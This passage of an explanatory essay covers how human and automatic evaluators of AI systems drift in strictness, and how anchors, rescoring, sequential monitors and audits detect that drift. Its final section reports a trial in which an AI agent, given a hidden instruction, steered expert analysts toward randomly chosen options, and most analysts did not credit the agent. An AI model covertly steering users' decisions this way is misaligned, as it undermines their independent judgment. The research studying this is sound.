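A company that tracked its own unchanged model on the site would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models with many votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. To correct each model's figures, they subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs that did not include that model. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

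The correction therefore removed most of the drift from models that weren't used to estimate it. This is good evidence that the drift was shared across models, but it doesn't show that the voters caused it. Harder questions would also have raised rejections for every model, and the correction would have worked just as well.

Subtracting the average rise in "both are bad" votes also has limits, because a higher threshold mostly affects borderline answers. A model whose answers are nearly all excellent would lose few votes to "both are bad", so the subtraction would make it look as if it had improved.

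Drift can also cancel out of comparisons in a small study. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether examples of a rhetorical pattern in research papers were annoying. One found 5.6 per cent of recent examples annoying in a first batch and 10.0 per cent in a second, labelled on a different day. The examples came in random order, so the change influenced all groups of papers alike. It therefore affected comparisons between groups less than the percentages themselves, even though every label was an absolute verdict.

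### Telling a higher threshold from closer scrutiny

Researchers can separate a higher threshold from closer scrutiny when they know the right answers. Suppose they plant errors in half of a set of replies. If *H* is the share of flawed replies that a rater rejects and *F* the share of sound ones, two standard measures are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first measures how well the rater tells flawed replies from sound ones. The second measures her reluctance to reject, so it falls as she becomes stricter.

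| | Flawed replies rejected | Sound replies rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| After her threshold rises | 90% | 34% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| After she learns to read more closely | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, used these measures to study what happens when blue dots become rare. Thresholds moved in opposite directions with and without feedback, but *d′* hardly changed, so people could tell the colours apart about as well as before. Without feedback, people became more willing to call dots blue. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are more like this group, because they don't learn whether a rejection was justified.

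Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment with saved answers that contain known flaws. They also suggest asking every voter to make a forced choice between the answers and to judge separately whether each is acceptable. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) similarly asked AI systems that review research papers to give each paper both a rating and a percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cut-offs between the 52nd and 58th. Two Gemini models had nearly the same cut-off, but one placed the median paper at the 75th percentile and the other at about the 57th. The ratings alone would not have shown whether the models differed in their cut-offs or in where they placed the papers.

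### The same pattern in synthetic speech

Researchers who build artificial voices have relied on absolute verdicts for much longer. Listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) had 304 people rate recordings from nine competitions held between 2008 and 2020. Within each competition, the new scores put the systems in almost the same order as the old ones (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.98), but the scores typically differed by 0.23 to 0.77 points. The new listeners were Japanese speakers judging English and heard a different mix of systems, so time is only one possible cause of the difference.

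A system's score depends on which other systems are in the test. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, tested older systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. According to Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, three older systems lost a full point but kept their order. Cooper and Yamagishi then tested only the best systems from their earlier collection. One voice lost 1.28 points when listeners heard it among the top 11, because people tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear.

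They suspect that this happens unintentionally as the technology improves. Tacotron 2, a well-known system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study, although they warn that the tests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Rankings were stable only where the differences were large. Among the top 11 systems, the rank correlation between the original test and the new one was 0.31. The original test had found only two significant differences among them, and both appeared again in the new test, but the other positions were mostly noise. AI models with nearly equal scores could likewise change rank without any drift.

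The speech results also suggest that standards can shift faster than they did on Chatbot Arena. Listeners adjusted to the recordings within a single test, whereas Chatbot Arena voters did not react to the strength of the models they had just seen. Standards may shift both within a session and over months, and an evaluator who controls for one can still miss the other.

### What comparisons cannot do

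Comparisons have advantages besides resisting a moved threshold. In experiments with online workers, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that comparisons were less noisy than scores and usually quicker to make, though each carried less information. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge aesthetic quality both ways. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert gave the highest or lowest score 81 per cent of the time. When they compared items in pairs, they agreed more closely on the order.

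Automatic judges don't always do better with comparisons. In *PRISM* (2026), one judge did slightly worse at ranking summaries when it compared pairs than when it scored each summary alone. Its answers depended partly on which summary came first, and averaging its answers across both orders removed only part of the gap.

A more basic limit is that comparisons reveal nothing about whether an answer is good enough. Ranking systems such as the one on Chatbot Arena usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which

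*P*(A beats B) = e^(*s_A*) / (e^(*s_A*) + e^(*s_B*))

and *s* is the strength of each system. Adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, just as an equal loss from every standard kilogram leaves the balance readings unchanged. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site sets the level by fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. That makes the scores comparable over time, but nobody can tell from them whether Mixtral's answers, or anyone else's, are acceptable.

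The gap matters in practice because developers often have a model write several replies and return the one that a reward model, trained on human comparisons, scores highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that that reply may be the least bad of many poor ones. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

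Rho and Lee's remedy is to let raters reject every reply. In their model, the chance of each choice is proportional to its weight. If reply A has a weight of 4, reply B of 2 and "neither" of 1, raters choose A 57 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent and neither 14 per cent. If they become stricter and the weight of "neither" doubles, the figures become 50, 25 and 25. A still wins two-thirds of the votes for either reply. Unlike the simpler model, this one guarantees that A's share stays steady, but only by assuming that the option to reject doesn't affect the choice between A and B. Rho and Lee call this assumption a tolerable approximation.

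The "neither" option supplies the missing level, since a reply counts as acceptable if its weight exceeds that of "neither". But that level is the raters' own threshold, so it shifts whenever their threshold drifts. Any measure of adequacy that an evaluator gets from people depends on what those people consider adequate.

Comparisons also drift if people change what they value. In the earlier example of the blunt and gentle replies, a rater who gave accuracy 40 per cent of the weight would prefer the gentle reply, but she would prefer the blunt one if she raised that weight to 70 per cent. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) looked for such changes by training models on people's past choices and testing them on later ones. Models trained only on the early years became less accurate on two of the five tasks, predicting which stories the press would pick up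 and which jokes readers would vote for, but not on the other three, which included peer review. How long comparisons stay valid therefore seems to depend on the subject.

A new interface can also change the results of comparisons. In 2025 LMArena began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting, and it passed the winning answer to the next two models as context. Counting these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

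### Training data from different years

Developers train models on both comparisons and absolute verdicts. Comparisons from 2023 and 2024 can usually go into the same dataset, because one person judged both replies in each pair on the same day. Labels such as "acceptable" are riskier to combine across years. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose at a rate equivalent to about 21 percentage points a year for the same models. If rejections of single replies rose at that rate, raters who rejected 15 per cent of replies one year would reject 36 per cent of equally good replies the next.

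The error would not average out, because replies from different years also differ in style. Suppose most 2023 replies are short and most 2024 replies are long. A model trained on the combined labels could learn that people dislike long replies, even though the 2024 raters were just stricter about all replies.

Fixed cut-offs have a similar problem. *AIR* (2025) found that training worked better on pairs whose preferred reply scored at least 8 than on pairs where it scored 6 or less. If the scorers became stricter, fewer but better replies would pass a cut-off of 8, and the developer might credit the resulting improvement to some other change in the training. Discarding absolute verdicts avoids this problem but loses information about whether replies are adequate. Rho and Lee note that raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark that neither response was valid, but its creators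 left those examples out.

Whether older labels need correcting depends on what they are used for. A developer who wants to please current users may give more weight to the recent, stricter labels. One who wants a fixed minimum standard has to adjust all the labels to the same strictness, for example by having raters in each period judge some of the same replies. Both need to know when each label was made, so merged datasets must keep each label's date.

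## Finding out whether the AI system, the automatic judge or the people changed

Having people judge the same replies in different years shows whether their standards have changed. A company whose AI system gets lower automatic scores than last year also needs to know whether the system got worse or the automatic judge got stricter. If the company has adjusted the judge to match new human ratings, the scores may also have fallen because the people became stricter. A wrong diagnosis can lead the company to withdraw a good update or ignore a real fault.

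### Three changes and three measurements

Anchor items, which are stored items with recorded earlier verdicts, make it possible to separate the causes. Suppose an evaluator stored 200 conversations in 2026, with scores from people and from an automatic judge. In 2028 the current raters and the current judge score those conversations again, and the judge also scores the system's new answers to the same kinds of question. Let *s* be the change in the quality of the system's answers by the standard of 2026, *j* the change in the judge's leniency, and *h* the change in people's leniency. The stored conversations haven't changed, so any change in their scores comes from whoever scored them:

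- change in people's scores for the anchors = *h*
- change in the judge's scores for the anchors = *j*
- change in the judge's scores for new items = *s* + *j*

Subtracting *j* from the change on new items leaves *s*. With some invented averages on a five-point scale:

| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on anchors | 3.6 | 3.1 | *h* = −0.5 |
| Judge on anchors | 3.9 | 3.7 | *j* = −0.2 |
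| Judge on new items | 4.0 | 4.1 | *s* + *j* = +0.1 |

The system improved by 0.3 points, but the automatic scores rose by only 0.1 because the judge became stricter. Human raters became stricter by even more, 0.5 points, so current raters would score the new answers 0.2 points lower than the 2026 raters would have scored the old ones (*s* + *h* = 0.3 − 0.5). A developer needs the 0.3 gain to decide whether to keep an update, and the 0.2 drop to judge whether users will be satisfied.

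If the judge doesn't rescore the anchors, the rise of 0.1 could come from many combinations of a better system and a stricter judge. If people don't rescore them, the evaluator still gets *s* right but won't notice that the judge has moved further from what people now accept. *s* is also less certain than either of the changes used to calculate it. If the changes on new items and on anchors each have an independent standard error of 0.1, *s* has a standard error of 0.14, so a gain of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero.

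Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, corrected for a difference between reviewers without using anchors. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, and the average score hardly changed. But a new reviewer had joined in May, and in the nine batches that both reviewers worked on, the new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer's. Zhang and Esposito used this overlap to estimate the difference and remove it. The adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

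Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that this correction can't remove drift that the two reviewers shared. Asking the reviewers to rescore some of the March recordings in August would have helped. Support tickets provide some evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers. From May, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. That supports the direction of the improvement but not its size, since applicants may also have become less inclined to complain.

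One correction per reviewer wouldn't have been enough, because the new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The new reviewer also flagged fewer critical failures. The reviewers disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and largely agreed on events, such as whether the video froze. Evaluators should therefore calculate *s*, *j* and *h* separately for each criterion. Clearer wording can also reduce these differences. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a school test whose rubric first asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details, and was revised to ask for "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement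 between raters by up to 30 per cent.

Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to automatic judges, and treat each new version of a judge as a new rater.

### When old items stand in for new ones

The calculation of *s* works only if the judge's leniency has changed by the same amount on the anchors as on the new items. Laboratories have a similar problem with reference materials, which need a property called commutability. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) explains in plain terms that the same amount of a substance must produce the same response in the reference material as in routine samples, whichever measuring system the laboratory uses.

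Linsinger and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that measured the volatility of a certified reference coal and got a result that differed from the official method's. The laboratory had calibrated its own method on other types of coal, so the reference coal did not represent the samples it normally measured. Correcting the method to match the reference coal could have made its everyday results worse.

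A control material is commutable only for a particular pair of methods. In AI evaluation, the two methods are a group of people and a version of the automatic judge, so commutability needs to be checked again when the judge is replaced. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* notes that when two methods disagree on a control material, it is hard to tell whether the material or the methods are responsible. Laboratories therefore also measure real patient samples with both methods and compare the disagreement on those samples with the disagreement on the control material.

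Evaluators can do the same by having people score some of the new items. In the example, the judge scored the anchors 0.6 points higher than people did in 2028. If the same gap holds for the new items, which the judge scored at 4.1, people should average about 3.5. If they average 3.0 instead, the anchors don't represent the new items, and the estimate of *s* is in doubt. This check can miss the problem described earlier, in which raters start to score flattery lower and flattery is more common in the stored replies than in new ones. If the judge has also started to score flattery lower, the gap between people and the judge stays the same, and *s* comes out too high.

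Passing the check also means little if the measurements are noisy. An older laboratory rule accepts a reference material if its results fall within the normal scatter of patient samples. Linsinger and colleagues point out that when the scatter is large, this rule accepts almost any material. They prefer to set a maximum acceptable difference in advance and accept the material only if the whole uncertainty interval falls within it. They tested three reference materials for metals in blood this way, using 42 patient samples, and most results were inconclusive. Human ratings also scatter widely, so an evaluator who adopts the stricter rule should expect many inconclusive results.

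Anchors can stop being representative of new items. Suppose the stored conversations are short chats, but by 2028 people use the system for long tasks. A new version of the judge scores short chats as before but long tasks half a point lower. Its scores on the anchors don't change, so the evaluator attributes the whole half-point drop to the system.

A judge can also memorise anchors. If someone publishes the stored conversations with their labels, developers may train a later judge on them, and it may then reproduce the labels. Suppose this judge is 0.4 points more lenient than its predecessor on everything else. Its anchor scores still match the old labels, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the system improved by 0.4 points. Scoring requires the conversations but not the labels, so evaluators can at least keep the labels private. People can memorise anchors too, as we saw with repeated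 ratings.

Evaluators therefore have to replace their anchors from time to time. Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch*, advise producers of reference materials for medical laboratories to start while they still have plenty of the old batch, and to measure the two batches alternately, preferably in one run. They also require at least three representative patient samples, because the old batch may have changed. Evaluators could similarly mix old anchors, new anchors and some current answers in one session. But they can't validate new anchors against old ones that have leaked. In the equivalent case, when a producer suspects that the old batch is unstable, Deprez and colleagues require a full study.

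They also warn against comparing each batch only with the one before it. If each new set of anchors made the scale 0.1 points more lenient, every replacement might look acceptable, but after five replacements the scale would have moved by half a point. Evaluators should hold back part of the original set for later comparisons. Chen and colleagues recommend fixed question-and-answer pairs as a stricter anchor, because the Chatbot Arena models in their study stayed the same but kept receiving new questions.

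### How examiners rescore old answers

School examinations have long used rescoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren and repeats some questions in later years. To check whether scoring has changed, it has current scorers rescore a set of answers from an earlier test, a procedure called trend scoring.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the tests, compares how often two scorers in the same year gave an answer the same score with how often current scorers match the earlier ones. The two rates should be within 8 percentage points of each other for simple questions and within 10 for more complex ones. In 2020, scorers rescored 1,000 answers from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. According to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*,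 the new scores matched the old ones in 77, 93 and 83 per cent of cases. Like other agreement rates, these figures don't show whether the scores that changed went up or down.

Researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, have found that comparing average scores before and after can be a badly misleading way to detect a change in scoring. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) traces the problem to how testers choose the old answers. Testers often take equal numbers of answers from each earlier score, so that rare scores are well represented. People who evaluate AI systems have the same incentive, because a random sample of a good system's answers would contain few failures.

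Suppose 80 per cent of a system's answers are good, and each time someone scores an answer, there is a 10 per cent chance of error. The first scoring passes 90 per cent of the good answers and 10 per cent of the bad ones, so the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent. Good answers that failed make up 8 per cent of all answers, and bad answers that failed make up 18 per cent, so nearly a third of the failed answers are good. By comparison, 97 per cent of the passed answers are good.

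An evaluator now takes 500 earlier passes and 500 earlier fails and sends them to raters who are exactly as strict as before:

| First verdict | Answers rescored | Passes on rescoring | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 500 | 439 | 88% |
| Fail | 500 | 173 | 35% |
| Whole sample | 1,000 | 612 | 61% |

The pass rate in the sample has risen from 50 to 61 per cent, although nobody's standards have changed. It rose because rescoring corrects many of the mistaken fails, and there are far fewer mistaken passes to correct. Even with 100 answers, this rise would typically be statistically significant on a standard test for paired verdicts.

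Weighting each row by its share of the original work corrects the pass rate. Since 74 per cent of the answers first passed and 26 per cent first failed, the corrected rate is 0.74 × 0.878 + 0.26 × 0.346 = 74 per cent, the same as the original rate.

A balanced sample can also hide a real change. Suppose the raters have become stricter and now pass only 75 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones. The pass rate in the balanced sample is still almost exactly 50 per cent, but reweighting shows that the pass rate across all the system's work has fallen from 74 to 61 per cent.

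McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, show that agreement measures are unreliable too. On both occasions in their example, scorers pass 90 per cent of the answers that passed before and 40 per cent of those that failed. The rows below differ only in how many earlier passes the tester put in the sample. Kappa measures agreement, allowing for agreement by chance.

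| Earlier passes in the sample | Passes on rescoring | Same verdict both times | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% (same as in the original scoring) | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |

A tester with the last sample would see stricter scorers, better raw agreement and worse kappa, all without any change in the scoring.

Reweighting corrects the average, but Donoghue and colleagues caution that it doesn't make the usual significance tests valid. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) tested an alternative that requires scoring the answers twice on the first occasion. The tester groups the answers by their first score, compares each group's second scores from that occasion with its new scores, and then combines the results across groups. In the example above, the two percentages would match in each group,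 at 88 per cent for the earlier passes and 35 per cent for the earlier fails.

In a large set of simulations, the ordinary paired test produced far too many false alarms when the sample was balanced. The new tests produced false alarms in about 2 per cent of cases on average, however the testers chose the sample, and still detected most real changes. Evaluators need to plan for this method in advance because they can't collect a second set of scores from 2026 later.

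The bias arises only when the scores used to choose the sample are also the baseline for the comparison. Petrova and Burden chose their 50 conversations by the automatic judge's scores, so comparing a second round of human ratings with the first would avoid this bias. But if the judge's scores vary from run to run, comparing its new scores with the ones used for the selection could show a change that never happened.

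### How much trained scorers drift

Once testers know the size of the drift, they can remove it. According to Center for Assessment, the usual correction is to subtract the difference between the average scores that the two groups of scorers gave on a representative sample. It doesn't usually matter which group scored more accurately, because the aim is to make the years comparable.

The correction may be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by three of the scoring company's staff on a testing programme used by several American states. Each year from 2016 to 2018, the programme checked how strict its scorers were by mixing in answers that experts had already scored. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scorers became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays,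 they became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on which aspect of the writing they were scoring. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

This is good evidence that a well-run programme can keep scoring steady for three years. It is weaker evidence about AI evaluation, where raters often have less training and the systems they judge change quickly. The experts' scores were also the fixed reference, so the study would have missed any drift that made those scores out of date. Center for Assessment points out that a test result can include many machine-marked questions, which reduces the effect of human scorers. Drift would have its full effect on a benchmark where a judge scores every answer.

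Individual scorers can change even when the average score stays steady. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the scorers of a national English-language writing examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency were not stable from year to year. An evaluator therefore can't measure a rater's strictness once and apply the same correction in later years.

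### Monitoring the judge against frozen labels

Examiners can rescore old answers once a year, but a company that runs an AI service may want to know within days if its judge has changed. The judge is often another company's model, and its owner can update it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor for this situation, which works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the evaluator sets aside some items with human labels and records the judge's average gap from those labels.
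2. While the judge scores new items, it also rescores an anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth item. The monitor picks the anchor at random.
3. The monitor compares the judge's new gap from the human label with the original average gap.
4. It multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by a number above 1 if the gap has moved in the suspected direction and below 1 if it has moved the other way.
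5. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

With scores and labels between 0 and 1, Li defines the gap as *g* = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2. To detect a stricter judge, the multiplier is

1 + *λ*(*g*₀ − *g*)

where *g*₀ is the original average gap and *λ* is the size of the step, chosen from earlier results only. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

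If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a total has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten totals, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, and each has a threshold of 100, so the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. This limit holds however often someone looks at the totals.

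If the judge starts scoring 0.2 lower, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and with *λ* = 1 the multiplier is 1.1. If every anchor showed this shift, the total would pass 100 after 49 rescorings, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. With one anchor after every five items, that would take about 245 items. Real gaps vary, so the total rises less smoothly.

According to Li, the usual practice is to run an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level on the most recent anchors every time a new result arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so running many of them makes at least one false alarm likely. In Li's simulations, this method raised an alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed. Twenty-seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have the same chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75. Li's monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 60 stable streams.

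An alarm from the anchors means that the judge has changed. To find changes in the system, Li runs another monitor on the judge's scores for new items, which looks for a fall in quality. A stricter judge can set off this main monitor as well, sometimes before enough anchors have accumulated to reveal the cause. The attribution rule therefore includes a waiting period, called a guard window:

| Alarms | Verdict |
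|---|---|
| None | No change detected |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the main alarm, or within the window after it | The judge changed |
| Main alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the window | The system changed |

Li tested the rule on HelpSteer2, a public collection of AI replies with human ratings. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the 300th. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the monitor reported a change of judge in all 60 runs. Elsewhere the paper gives the detection rate for this set-up as 97 per cent, apparently because it excludes two alarms that came before the change. Detection typically took about 500 items. On a second collection, of summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a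 rescoring after every twentieth item, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

The monitor never attributed the change to the system in this experiment, but the test was easy in that respect because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. Li therefore also tested the original judge with a stricter prompt, which included the instruction to "reserve 4 for flawless work". With a window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. A window of 300 reduced this to 10, but the rule then took longer to identify the system as the cause when it really had changed.

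The number of anchors mattered even more. In a test with an artificially stricter judge, a short window, 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Checking the system more intensively made such errors more common, because the main monitor then reacted sooner to the judge's lower scores. The anchors also need to cover the same range of topics as the new items. Li's monitor pools all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as code.

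All of this assumes that the stored human labels remain right. Suppose people and the judge both gave an anchor 0.8 in 2026, but by 2028 people would give it 0.6. If the judge still gives 0.8, it no longer agrees with people, but the monitor raises no alarm because the score matches the stored label. If the company then updates the judge to give 0.6, the monitor raises an alarm even though the update restored the agreement. In the notation used earlier, the monitor measures *j* and treats *h* as zero.

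Li acknowledges this problem and recommends periodically relabelling the anchors by the current standard. Evaluators should keep the old labels, because the difference between the old and new labels measures *h*, how far people's judgments have shifted.

### Meta's system for auditing the people as well

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system Meta uses to evaluate AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. The system checks the human labels too. An automatic judge and a human reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators then audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. Meta also mixes conversations with known labels into the reviewers'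 normal work without telling them, and updates its reference set with newly settled cases.

When reviewers and the judge disagree, Meta doesn't assume that either is right. It may correct the label, rewrite the guidelines or improve the judge.

Luo and Gao use a standard formula to show how labelling errors affect a reported rate:

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of defective conversations that the labeller flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound conversations that the labeller wrongly flags. The formula adds the flags from defective conversations, TPR × *p*, to those from sound ones, FPR × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true defect rate.

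Suppose 20 per cent of conversations are defective, and raters flag 90 per cent of the defective ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The raters then become stricter, and the two rates rise to 95 and 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 conversations:

| | Defective ones flagged (of 200) | Sound ones flagged (of 800) | Observed defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 180 | 80 | 26% |
| After | 190 | 160 | 35% |

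The observed defect rate rises from 26 to 35 per cent although the system is no worse. Most of the increase comes from sound conversations, because there are four times as many of them as defective ones.

An evaluator who knows the new error rates can recover the true defect rate, since (0.35 − 0.2)/(0.95 − 0.2) = 0.2. Using the old rates gives (0.35 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.31, which would make it look as though defects had risen by more than half. Luo and Gao therefore say that evaluators must estimate the error rates again after any change to the product, its users, the guidelines, the judge or the method of producing the reference labels.

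Their main measure of labelling quality is TPR − FPR, which they call the net detection rate. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who does no better than chance. It also determines how much of a real change appears in the reported figures. At a net detection rate of 0.55, a true fall of 10 points in the defect rate appears as a fall of 5.5 points.

However, the net detection rate can stay the same when strictness changes. If TPR rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and FPR from 0.1 to 0.2, the difference between them stays at 0.75. But if 20 per cent of items have true defects, the observed defect rate rises from 25 to 35 per cent. An evaluator who wants to detect drift has to track TPR and FPR separately.

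In Meta's first audit, the judge's net detection rate for failures caused by the agent's own abilities was −0.022, about the same as guessing. The judge had been in use for more than a year, and each of its components had looked acceptable. The human reviewers working alongside it had been making up for its errors. The rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.55 in later audits.

The judge probably did improve, but the audits can't show how much of the rise came from the judge. Over the continuous record of one agent, Meta also revised its guidelines, trained its reviewers and changed the samples it audited, and the reviewers' own net detection rate rose too. Luo and Gao call for repeated audits of the reference labels, but their published results don't compare old and new audit verdicts on the same conversations. Without that comparison, drift among the auditors could be mistaken for a change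 in the agents. In the example above, if the auditors had become stricter along with the raters, they might still have measured error rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The corrected defect rate would then have been 31 per cent, with no sign that anyone's standards had changed.

Late in the record, the human reviewers' labels began to agree with the audit on every measure. Luo and Gao don't accept that the reviewers had become perfect, and they say that nobody should report a net detection rate for the reviewers after that point. They don't give a cause for the agreement. An audit can measure reviewers' errors only if it reaches its verdicts independently of them, and complete agreement could also mean that this independence had been lost.

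## How AI use changes the experts who supply the reference

Experts with the independence that Meta's auditors needed become harder to find as more experts use AI in their daily work. Experts also need to be in practice and able to understand the work they judge. A doctor who retired before AI arrived may judge independently but be out of practice, and a mathematician who is both independent and skilled may be unable to follow a new proof. Suitable experts can therefore become scarce in three ways, and each damages a chain of calibrations differently.

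| What runs short | What happens to the chain |
|---|---|
| Experts whose judgment AI hasn't influenced | It bends into a loop, because the system under test has helped to set the reference |
| Experts who keep or acquire the skill | It stays intact, but the reference is less accurate and every calibration below it inherits the error |
| Experts who can judge work beyond their own ability | It stops short of the items that matter, as if an inspector with kilogram weights had to check a scale for lorries |

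Agreement between raters is a poor guide to how AI use has changed them. Raters influenced by the same source agree more. Those who lose skill usually agree less, because careless errors differ from person to person, but they would still agree if they had all stopped looking for the same fault. People who can't follow a piece of work may also all agree that it looks fine.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

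According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment has changed. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service. The analysts had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

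*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for four decisions the analysts faced. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could count each farm equally or weight it by its production. They also chose between two statistical methods, and between studying all members and studying only the farms enrolled in the service. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case.

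For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even when analysts had already taken a side, they switched in 60 per cent of cases where the agent disagreed. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

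Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An evaluator who reads experts' written justifications therefore can't tell which experts reached their verdicts alone. The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence, because people who justify a statistical method normally give their reasons without saying where they came from.

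The analysts arguably made no mistakes by following the agent, since both options were reasonable, but these small choices added up, and chance largely settled what most of the analysts advised the cooperative to do. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker direct effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

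The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary agent would sway an expert in her own field. Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to take sides, used a single task with artificial data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not farming, nearly a third of whom had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 people had started. However, neither more experienced analysts nor those who trusted AI less were reliably harder to sway, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

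### How the reference moves towards the judge

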